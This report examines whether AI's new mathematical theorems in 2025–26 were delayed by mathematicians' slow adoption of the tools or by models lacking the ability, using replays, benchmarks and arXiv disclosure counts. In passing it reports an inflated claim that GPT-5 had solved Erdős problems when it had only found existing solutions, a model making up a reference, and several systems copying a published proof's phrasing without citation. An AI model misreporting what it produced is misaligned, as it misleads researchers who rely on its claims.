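# How much mathematicians' slow adoption of AI tools delays AI's research results

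## What lies between a capable model and a new theorem

Mathematical research produces theorems, which are new statements that have been proved by a gapless argument from accepted facts. Since 2025 large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, have begun to find such proofs. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the best secondary school pupils, by solving five of its six problems. New theorems that mathematicians credited to AI remained rare for the rest of that year and became frequent only in 2026.

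Part of that gap may exist because the models could not yet do research, and part because mathematicians had capable tools and did not use them. If mathematicians were slow to adopt the tools, unused ability can build up at any time, and wider use alone would produce more theorems. If the models fell short, new theorems will arrive roughly when better models do, whatever mathematicians' habits.

The main events so far:

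- 19 July 2025: OpenAI announces its IMO gold-medal score, two days before Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, reports it.
- Winter 2025–26: hobbyists with public models start to solve open problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.
- 20 May 2026: OpenAI (2026) announces that an unreleased model has disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946.
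- 19 July 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posts a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, an event that Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, describes.
- 1 August 2026: OpenAI publishes ten results from Astra, a model it has not yet released, in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.
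- 8 September 2026: OpenAI claims a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI releases 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 groups of problems, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge releases a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which volunteers certify a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

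### Olympiad problems and open problems

The people who set an olympiad problem know the answer, and they know it has a short proof that a gifted teenager can find in an afternoon. With an open research problem, nobody knows whether the statement is true, whether existing methods are enough to settle it, or whether a proof will take one page or three hundred.

In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts. At least a couple of the questions had been open for years before the people who set them found solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the questions differ from competition problems because the solver has to build a whole argument within a specialised field, and it is hard to establish that the argument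 is correct without an expert in that field.

An olympiad medal is therefore weak evidence about research, and it may be weak evidence even about progress at olympiads. Epoch AI, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, argued the second point within weeks of the contest in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The article starts from the difficulty ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on whose scale 5 is very easy and 50 is "brutal". The five problems that the models solved rate 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25. The one they failed rates 50, and no model found even its final answer.

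Earlier systems had already solved problems as hard as those five. Google's Deep Think had solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30 by May 2025, and AlphaProof, a specialised Google system, had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. Among models already on sale before the 2025 contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 25 and earned large partial credit on both problems rated 15, although the testers had it write 32 attempts each time and choose the best. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals showed better reliability but no new ability. Each experimental model had a single submission and produced five complete proofs without a logical gap.

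The conclusion about reliability is well supported. The claim of "no new ability" is harder to defend because, as Epoch AI concedes, the contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50 on which a model could have shown a new ability. In the same tests, every public model also failed the problem rated easiest on Chen's scale, which suggests that a scale for human difficulty is a rough guide to what machines find hard. Part of the gain came from longer thinking. Members of OpenAI's olympiad team told Scientific American that letting the model work for hours brought surprising improvements.

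July 2025 is thus a poor date to measure the delay from. Public models could nearly solve olympiad problems before then, and the contest did not test research. Each theorem needs its own starting point, its *ability date*, which is the release or first-use date of the earliest model that could have produced it.

### The chain of steps

After a model becomes able to solve a problem, someone with access to the model must give it the problem, and someone must check the answer. An author must then write up the argument and post it, and a journal's expert referees must judge it. Finally, other mathematicians must understand the result and use it.

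Someone who has the model must pick a problem and think it worth asking the model to attempt. In the Jacobian case, Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the problem, and Alpöge put Anthropic's model Claude Fable to work on it. How often mathematicians ask is hard to observe. *Disclosed use*, meaning AI use that authors state in their papers, gives only a lower bound on actual use, since some authors will say nothing. *Substantive use* touches the mathematics itself, meaning proofs, the formulation of problems, or the translation of proofs into computer code. Help with English, ordinary programming or finding references does not count. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than twenty mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, and the use he heard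 about most was learning techniques from unfamiliar literature. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez made substantive use of ChatGPT when he had it construct a cellular automaton with special properties for his research.

A checker has to settle whether the proof is correct, whether the result is new, and whether it answers the intended question. The number of expert hours this takes, the *checking time*, varies enormously. The Jacobian conjecture states that if a map built from polynomials has the same nonzero Jacobian determinant everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. Alpöge's map has determinant −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so no map can undo it. A computer can quickly confirm both facts. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date their independent check to 20 July, the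 day after the match-day post that Roytburg describes.

Long arguments need more help with checking. A *formal proof* is written in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks proofs from basic logical axioms, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is a shared library of formal mathematics) listed four conditions for a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement must say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, the code must compile, its final theorem must be that same statement, and independent checkers must accept the proof.

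None of this establishes that an idea is new. A Christmas 2025 claim to have solved an Erdős problem failed within hours because Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. OpenAI's ten August results each came with a Lean certificate, but specialists needed several days to find that the proof on sphere packing in high dimensions relied on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports Miller's complaint that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. The Lean code may also prove something other than what the paper argues, as a Cambridge team found with Navier–Stokes, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

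*Digestion* is the work mathematicians do to understand and use a proof after they know it is correct. Mathew said that one can check the Jacobian counterexample, but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". Understanding AI cites an older warning from the mathematician William Thurston. Early in his career, he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but explained them poorly. Other mathematicians left the area, and research in it declined.

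### Three meanings of output

"Research output" can therefore mean a preprint (a manuscript posted before any journal has reviewed it), a checked result, or an absorbed result, which other mathematicians understand and build on. The length of the delay depends heavily on which meaning is used.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked quickly, but mathematicians have barely begun to absorb it. Alpöge made the discovery late on 15 November 2026, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He then asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to enter the stock market. He posted a four-page note and the code on 20 November. By the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of code. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet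 mastered the mathematics around his argument. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Counting preprints gives short delays but includes some work that does not survive. OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Delays are long if we count only results that mathematicians have absorbed, but much of that time has nothing to do with reluctance to use AI. For example, a number theorist may spend a year working through a proof that AI wrote.

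The delays at the separate steps do not simply add up, because the steps overlap. Suppose that checking a proof takes four weeks and writing it up takes six, and that the author starts writing two weeks into the checking. The paper is ready after eight weeks instead of ten. Halving the checking time would not make it ready any sooner, because the writing would still end in week eight. Mathematicians can also use a result before it has been refereed. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week after the unit distance disproof, human researchers had adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture. The delay caused by slow adoption is therefore how much sooner the result would have arrived if people had asked a model earlier, with everything else unchanged.

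The slowest step can also change. When models solved few open problems, finding a proof was the slowest step. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, warned at the July 2026 congress that results could start arriving faster than people can review them. By late November there were signs of this in number theory. Dongryul Kim, a postdoctoral researcher in London, told the Financial Times that he did not know whether anyone yet understood an OpenAI proof from October that bears directly on his work, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026).

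### Two explanations for the delay

*Adoption delay* is the delay in a result when an available model could produce it but nobody has yet used the model that way. Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, sees this kind of delay in mathematics. He reported that in a single day with GPT-5.5 Pro he did routine work that would previously have taken weeks. He said most mathematicians do not realise that this is possible, and he expects some to stay sceptical "until the very end". The winter Erdős results lend support to his view, since most came from hobbyists and undergraduates using models that any professor could have used.

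*Missing ability* is delay that exists because no model of the time could produce the result, however it was used. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in the use of Lean, told Roytburg in July 2026 that a delicate 150-page proof needs hundreds of steps and that language models tend to bridge the gaps with plausible filler. His description was out of date within two months. By September OpenAI had a 166-page paper on Navier–Stokes, with a Lean confirmation, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. OpenAI used a model that it called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, so the result came with a stronger model, as one would expect if missing ability caused the earlier delay.

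Saha was talking about routine work in his own field, while Buzzard was talking about long, delicate proofs, so both may be right. Estimating how much each kind of delay contributes requires examining individual results. For each one, the disputed question is whether an earlier model that was already available could have produced it.

Researchers can test this directly with a *replay*, in which they give an older model a problem that someone solved later, to see whether the model could have solved it earlier. Success is good evidence of adoption delay, but failure is less conclusive because the wording of the request matters. Two of the winter's hobbyists found that GPT-5.2 made little progress once they told it that a problem was unsolved.

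A *fixed-budget test* gives every model the same open problems, tools, time and money, with no human guidance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran one on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. They gave each of five AI systems $300 per problem and required a proof or disproof in Lean. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems (3%). Bloom had picked the 68 for their interest and difficulty, so the result is weak evidence about easier open questions. It still helps balance the timeline above, which lists only successes. Even the stronger model behind the October manuscripts produced publishable results on only 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave it, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

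## Finding the earliest model that could have done it

Dividing a delay between missing ability and slow adoption requires knowing when the first model that could produce the result was released. Researchers can't observe that date directly, but if one model fails at the problem and a later one solves it, the date falls between their releases. Suppose a model released in January fails, one released in April succeeds, and a mathematician announces the result in September. The delay up to January is due to missing ability, and the delay since April is due to slow adoption. Assigning the months in between requires testing a model released in February or March.

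The end of this bracket set by a model's failure is less certain than the end set by a success, because a failure shows only that the model did not solve the problem with that prompt, in that time and in that number of attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, about how many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size, and Astra found a proof in one of them. If a model succeeds one time in three, the chance that every attempt fails drops below 5% only with eight or more attempts, and many tests allow just one.

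An ability date also depends on a budget, because even a weak model might find a short proof by chance if it had unlimited attempts. A model therefore counts as able to produce a result only if it could have done so at a cost somebody would plausibly have paid. Researchers can bracket the date in three ways: replays, fixed-budget tests, and tests on problems whose solutions exist but have never been made public.

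### The unit distance disproof and its replay

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A rescaled grid does slightly better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Because log log n grows without limit, the exponent approaches 1, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. His grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. OpenAI's model replaced them with number systems that have richer symmetries, and used Golod–Shafarevich theory to show that suitable systems exist. The resulting arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014.

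OpenAI described the model as general-purpose and said that it produced the proof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems. On the day of the announcement, nine outside mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The paper traces the crucial ideas, "at least in retrospect", to existing work in number theory, so they were available to any model trained on that work.

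Xiao Ma, a mathematician who had earlier made progress on Hilbert's sixth problem, then obtained the same result from GPT-5.5 Pro, a public model. Erik Hoel read the transcript and described it in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. Ma told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then had it expand on one of them. Hoel argued that a company cannot claim a new ability without controls, meaning attempts by its previous models on the same problem. Otherwise the success might come from a long search through many problems, better prompting, or something unusually easy about this one. He asked whether GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.3 could have done it too, and observed that nobody knew which was the most recent version that could not be coaxed into it.

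According to Hoel's paraphrase, Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model shifts the "intelligence curve" and so makes such discoveries easier. Hoel was unimpressed because, based on the transcript, the shift might only mean that the model no longer needs to be told a solution exists.

Brown and Hoel can both be right, because a model's ability on a problem is a success rate at a given cost. Suppose an old model finds a proof once in 200 attempts and a new one finds it half the time, at $50 per attempt. Someone who knows which problem to try needs about $10,000 with the old model and $100 with the new one, both of which are affordable. Someone who doesn't know, and must put the same effort into each of the 652 open Erdős problems on Bloom's website, needs about $6.5 million with the old model and $65,000 with the new one. Brown's shift therefore matters a great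 deal for that kind of search, even though the old model "could" solve the problem all along. OpenAI measured how often its models solved the unit distance problem with varying amounts of computing, which is the right sort of measurement. Meeting Hoel's demand would mean doing the same for the older models.

Ma's hint gave the model a direction, which was valuable because mathematicians widely believed the conjecture to be true, as Boldt (2026) recalls in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*. It also removed a reason to give up. When Epoch AI tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think on unsolved problems for its *FrontierMath* open-problems collection, the models sometimes recognised a problem as open and stopped. A user in April 2026 could have given both kinds of help without knowing the answer, by telling the model in one session that a proof exists and in another that a disproof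 exists. This would have doubled the cost and left more false proofs to check. The hint therefore only slightly weakens the replay as evidence of ability, and Ma gained a larger advantage from knowing which problem to pick.

If GPT-5.5 Pro was the first public model able to find the disproof, mathematicians who had used it on its first day would have gained less than four weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026) and announced the disproof 27 days later. The internal model must have found the argument before the announcement, since outside mathematicians had already checked and rewritten it by then.

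An older model may also have been able to do it. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a replay without internet access using Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google already offered in March. A *scaffold* (or harness), a program that calls a model many times and organises its work, ran 15 rounds of exploration and carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The resulting 22-page draft reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. If the draft is sound, the ability date moves back to March or earlier and the adoption delay grows to two months or more.

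The paper presents the draft as *pursuing* a bound, which is a weaker claim than having a proof that experts have checked. The developers also ran their scaffold after the disproof was public, so nobody could have used that combination in March. Because a scaffold is a way of using a model, this report's definitions count its absence as adoption delay, but it would be unfair to blame reluctant mathematicians, since even a professor eager to use Gemini in March would not have had the scaffold. Without a documented failure by an older model, the bracket also has no early end.

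Two other replays also suggest a short adoption delay. The unit distance disproof inspired mathematicians to disprove the sum-product conjecture over the real numbers, which held that any finite set of numbers must have either very many different sums or very many different products. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) then gave GPT-5.5 Pro the problem with three generic prompts, which told it to plan a proof, write it and review it. The model disproved the conjecture in seven of eight trials, and in the eighth it flagged a gap in its own argument. Huang's replay is better than Ma's because it reports a success rate and uses no prompts written for the problem. The human disproof came before Huang's paper, which is dated 24 July, three months after GPT-5.5 appeared, so the delay was at most about three months.

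The case of *non-sofic groups* is less clear. These are infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate, and whether any exist was an open question until one of OpenAI's ten August results answered it. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that two weaker public models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, soon proved the same thing in ordinary chat windows, and he infers an "overhang" of proofs that nobody had asked for. However, chat products can often search the web, and OpenAI's proof was already online, so a convincing replay would have to block the model's access to it. Brown also acknowledged that OpenAI had tried Astra on other major problems without success. The ten results therefore come from an unstated number of attempts, and replaying one of them is weak evidence for the size of an overhang.

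### The same problems and the same budget for every model

In a fixed-budget test, the testers ask every model every question on the list, so the scores don't depend on whether mathematicians think of the question, overcome doubts about AI or pay for a subscription. FrontierMath Erdős is the clearest example, and its comparison between models is unusually strict. Besides the $300 limit, Adamczewski and Bloom allow each model one attempt per conjecture and 72 hours of work. The model has no network access, but it can use Lean, computer algebra software and a stored copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

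Pre-release GPT-6 Astra had the only two successes. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored 0%. These first scores do not include later models such as Claude Opus 5.5.

Astra disproved one conjecture, about networks that are nearly two-colourable, for $218 in 15 hours, and proved another, about the prime factors of sums, for $247 in 16 hours. Including further runs outside the rules, it solved the first in all six attempts and the second in all four. The bracket is narrow for these two problems because Astra solves them almost every time, while the best earlier public models failed. Each earlier model had only one attempt, so it might succeed occasionally, but probably not nearly as often as Astra. If a mathematician had published either result in the autumn of 2026 with Astra's help, most of the delay before then would have been because earlier models couldn't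 solve the problem.

The further runs also show how much a score depends on spending. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000. With over $220,000 in total, larger budgets and several attempts per problem, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, including the oldest on Erdős's list, posed in 1931. If a company announced those five successes without the failures and compared them with a single cheap attempt by its previous model, the new model would look better than it is.

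Requiring a Lean proof, by contrast, lowers scores. A model may find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard theorems that are not yet in Mathlib. Ma's replay did not require a Lean proof from GPT-5.5 Pro.

The list itself creates a larger bias against old models. By the time Bloom chose the 68 conjectures, hobbyists and companies had spent months running models on Erdős's questions, so the problems that older models could solve easily were no longer open. If a model can solve ten of 100 open problems and users find eight of those solutions, a tester who then runs it on the remaining 92 will record two successes, or 2%, and may conclude that the model was never much good. The faster people adopted a model, the more this kind of test underrates it. This is how GPT-5.5 can score zero on FrontierMath Erdős while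 its Pro version can disprove the unit distance conjecture, which was no longer on the list.

For the same reason, a fixed-budget test on open problems cannot show when a model could first have produced an existing result, but it can measure unused ability. If GPT-5.5 had solved some of the 68 problems, anyone could have obtained those results since April by asking it. It solved none, which would be unlikely if its average success rate were above about 4% per attempt. So in August 2026, a single $300 attempt with a public model at each of the most prominent Erdős problems would have solved few, if any.

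Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier run that included less prominent problems. A proof-searching program by Tsoukalas and colleagues attempted all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had written in Lean by then, regardless of how interesting they were. It settled nine, and Adamczewski and Bloom count four Erdős problems as unambiguously solved. A random sample of open questions would estimate unused ability better than either list, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) takes that approach with conjectures that mathematicians had stated themselves.

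### Problems with unpublished answers

First Proof, the project behind the February challenge, uses questions whose answers its contributors have found but not published. Everyone therefore knows that solutions exist, but a model cannot find them online. First Proof has now run three rounds, which differ a good deal.

For the February round of *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took ten questions from their own research, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and posted the answers in encrypted form. Beforehand they tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with a single attempt and no follow-up. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the best public models proved two of the ten. Outsiders then had a week to improve on that, and their scaffolds solved one more.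 OpenAI's internal model appeared to get five right and Google's Aletheia six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together the two systems solved about eight.

Scientific American suggests that the gap between three and eight could come from stronger unreleased models, better internal scaffolds, or undisclosed help from mathematicians. Google said that no human had intervened. OpenAI's case is less clear. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the work a one-week "side-sprint" and conceded that the method left a lot to be desired. It also reports that mathematicians with expertise in the relevant fields worked alongside the models, which the rules did not allow if they contributed mathematical ideas. The February scores are thus decent evidence about public models but poor evidence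 of what OpenAI's model could do alone. The difference hardly mattered to mathematicians outside the companies, who could not use the stronger systems.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers closed these loopholes in the second round. They ran every system themselves and admitted only public models, or scaffolds that call public models. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at ten problems with human proofs of up to eight pages. Thirty expert referees graded the 39 solutions much as a journal would, without knowing which system had written each one. A solution passed if the referees judged it essentially flawless or in need of only minor corrections.

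Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, points out that this figure combines the results of four systems and is not a score for any of them. Nine of the survey's authors developed or led one of the systems tested. A later press release, First Proof (2026), gives enough detail to work out individual scores of five for GPT-5.5 Pro and seven for ProofCouncil, a scaffold built by an academic team.

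In October the organisers allowed human proofs of up to twelve pages and began deducting points for wrong answers. The table compares the three rounds.

| Round | Human proofs up to | Single public model | Best scaffold on public models | Companies' unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5 pages | 2 of 10 (best of those tried) | 3 of 10 (all efforts combined) | OpenAI 5, Google 6 |
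| May–June 2026 | 8 pages | GPT-5.5 Pro: 5 of 10 | ProofCouncil: 7 of 10 | not admitted |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | GPT-6 Astra: 7 of 10 | ProofCouncil: 9 of 10 | not admitted |

The problems and the marking changed between rounds, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the last two rounds. But the permitted length of the human proofs rose each time, so easier problems are unlikely to explain the increase from two to five to seven. Most of that increase is probably real improvement in the models.

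This gives a rough ability date for a kind of result rather than a single theorem. A mathematician who had a fresh lemma (a smaller statement needed for a larger proof) in February 2026 and did not try a public model on it lost little, because the model would probably have failed. From late April, the odds of success on a short but non-routine lemma were about even, and GPT-5.5 Pro cost roughly $12 per problem. The contributors had to choose problems that need a nonstandard insight, so the ability date for routine lemmas must be earlier.

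The trial runs before the second round show how easily a tester can set the ability date too late. In the last week of April the organisers gave the candidate problems to several public models, including the ordinary GPT-5.5 at its highest effort settings, with a limit of 30 minutes. None solved any of the ten problems that went into the benchmark. About a month later GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version of the same model, passed on five. The comparison is not quite fair, because the organisers used the trial runs to exclude problems that a standard approach could solve. Still, a tester who relied on the half-hour runs would have concluded that those five problems needed a model later than GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 Pro was already available.

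Scaffolds make the date even harder to determine. ProofCouncil beat the plain OpenAI model by two problems in each of the last two rounds, though in October it cost $1,888, compared with $36 for the plain model. A scaffold can also lower a model's score. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists MerLean's base models as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. MerLean got four problems right and Astra alone got seven, according to the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). If Astra had been tested only through MerLean, it would have looked much weaker than it was.

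We also can't tell when a model could first have solved a problem from how hard the problem was for people. In the second round, no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth of MIT, who estimated that it had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time. But one system solved a problem on equations with random noise that had taken three specialists four to five weeks, using a new approach that impressed the referees.

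### Old answers, hidden failures and better prompts

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom quickly showed that the model had only found existing solutions, according to Live in the Future. Anyone who accepted the claim would have dated AI's ability to solve these problems to 2025, though GPT-5 had not solved them, and would have counted every later month as delay caused by mathematicians.

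Most cases fall between copying and discovery. One problem in First Proof's second round was a variant of a result about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz of Brown University had proved and published. Three systems solved it, all by translating his proof into the new setting, and several solutions borrowed his phrasing without citing him. Schwartz had predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could do this fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. The test is a sound way to date when models could adapt a known proof, but it gives little evidence of when a model could have found the original.

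Unreported failures also distort the estimated date of the earliest capable model. Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao as saying that "successes are announced and failures are not". OpenAI found the unit distance proof while working through a collection of problems, and the number of failures affects how likely a professor with one subscription would have been to have the same luck. OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had attempted for its October manuscripts, but about half of the manuscripts were unverified when they came out, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), so the number of successes was uncertain.

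The effect of a better prompt can also be mistaken for that of a better model. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes a prompt that OpenAI released along with a proof. The prompt tells the model to divide the work among as many as 64 parallel agents, and a mathematician named Sutherland thinks most of it serves to make the model put in the effort. Because OpenAI published the prompt, a tester can give it to the previous model to learn whether the model or the prompt made the difference, but nothing obliged the company to publish it. Boldt notes that the norms mathematicians have drawn up for AI-assisted results do not cover disclosure of the prompts or the exact software. Without those details, a tester has to guess at them, and a failed replay may only mean that the guess was wrong.

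## Measuring how many mathematicians use AI, and for what

Because GPT-5.5 Pro could prove about half of First Proof's short lemmas, the adoption delay from late April 2026 onwards depends on how many mathematicians were using such models and what they asked them to do. Researchers have tried to measure this by reading authors' disclosures, questioning mathematicians, running software that detects AI-written text, and counting submissions. These methods err in different directions, so a disagreement between them can reveal an error in one.

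### Use in 2025

Most of the evidence from 2025 comes from conversations. For *The Social Proof*, a blogger with a mathematical background interviewed 30 mathematicians, from doctoral students to emeritus professors. To avoid leading them, the interviewer asked how they had started their latest problem before asking about AI. The mathematicians had begun to use AI to search for known results, typeset handwritten notes, write small programs and, occasionally, prove technical lemmas. Thomas Bitoun, a professor in Shanghai, used Google's Gemini to find a reference that the experts he had asked could not supply, but the same answer also included a made-up reference. *Mathematics* (2025), an essay from that November, mentions colleagues who used chatbots to find unfamiliar literature and write working code.

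One person chose the 30 interviewees, many of them in France, so their answers can't tell us what percentage of mathematicians use AI. The answers also don't show whether mathematicians who kept larger problems from the models had never thought of asking or had asked and got nonsense. In First Proof's February 2026 round, the best public models proved two of ten lemmas, which suggests that most requests for help with larger problems would have failed.

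### What authors disclose

*The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) is the largest count of AI use in mathematics papers. It covers all 32,944 papers posted between 1 March and 20 August 2026 under a mathematics heading on arXiv, the server that carries most mathematics preprints. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, filled in a questionnaire for each paper about what the authors said they had used AI for. The model had to quote the sentence behind every answer, and it did not judge the mathematics. It found 3,575 papers that disclose some use of AI, of which 1,712 disclose substantive use.

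The table gives the share of each month's submissions, calculated from the paper's counts.

| | March | April | May | June | July | 1–20 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 5,265 | 5,097 | 5,525 | 6,106 | 6,464 | 4,487 |
| Any disclosed use | 4.7% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 14.9% | 24.1% |
| Substantive use | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 14.1% |
| Help with proofs | 0.9% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 9.9% |
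| Help with language and formatting | 3.1% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 9.1% | 14.3% |

Over the whole period, AI helped to construct proofs in 1,225 papers, formalize or verify mathematics in 427, and formulate problems in 146. Jin and colleagues count these uses as substantive, along with a residual category, other research assistance (289 papers). Language and formatting was the most common use (2,108 papers), ahead of code and computation (1,229) and literature and references (524). These numbers overlap because one paper can report several uses. Among papers that disclosed any AI use, the share disclosing a substantive one rose from 29% in March to 58% in August.

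The share with substantive use rose about tenfold, from 1.39% to 14.09%, in about 147 days, from the middle of March to the middle of the August sample. That is 3.3 doublings, or one every 44 days on average. The doubling time fell from roughly 58 days between March and June to 32 days between June and August.

Extending this curve would give a misleading forecast, because at one doubling every 44 days, every mathematics paper would disclose substantive use by mid-December 2026. Growth has to slow as disclosure approaches the share of authors who use AI for mathematics and are willing to say so. The count ends before any slowing, so it can't be used to estimate that share.

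The count has no error rate yet, because more than ten volunteers are still checking a sample of the questionnaires by hand. Some of the other numbers look unchecked. The paper reports that the average submission has 1.93 pages and 105,757 characters, which cannot both be right, and it labels arXiv's category for commutative algebra "Algebraic Combinatorics". These mistakes probably don't threaten the main finding. If the model wrongly flagged a fixed share of papers every month, the error would inflate March's small figure proportionally more than August's, so correcting it would make the growth steeper.

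Like every count of disclosed use, this one is only a lower bound on actual use. Disclosures also trail use by weeks or months, because a paper posted in May may describe work done over the winter.

The 1,712 papers with substantive AI use have 2,764 authors, of whom 83.6% appear on only one such paper and 11.4% on two. One author appears on 20. The use is spread over many people, although authors in the United States and China account for about two-thirds of it. Few mathematicians post several papers in six months, and 37% of these papers date from the last 20 days of the count, which left their authors little time for another. The 83.6% therefore does not show that most people tried AI once and gave up.

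### A week of papers read by hand

Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, did the same on a small scale without using AI. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026), he opened every new paper in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory, from 14 to 18 September 2026, and sorted the 152 papers by what their authors said about AI.

| | Papers | No statement | Statement that no AI was used | AI only for language, typesetting or figures | AI for mathematics |
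|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical analysis | 76 | 42 | 2 | 4 | 28 |
| Representation theory | 76 | 43 | 4 | 4 | 25 |
| Both | 152 | 85 (55.9%) | 6 (3.9%) | 8 (5.3%) | 53 (34.9%) |

The two fields hardly differ. Because more than half of the papers have no statement, the true share that used AI for mathematics could be anywhere from 35%, if no silent author used it, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible. De Bie wrote to all the authors, about 300 people, and asked for a statement on whether they had used AI. By mid-October he had 33 replies, and several authors had promised to add a statement. Some authors who disclose AI use refuse to name the model.

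Most of the gap between his 34.9% and the figures of Jin and colleagues for the same two fields, 7.86% and 5.57%, comes from the dates, so it does not show that use multiplied by five. Their figures are averages over nearly six months of steep growth. During those months the two fields together had about 1.3 times the rate for all mathematics. If they kept that lead in August, when the overall rate was 14.1%, their rate was about 18%.

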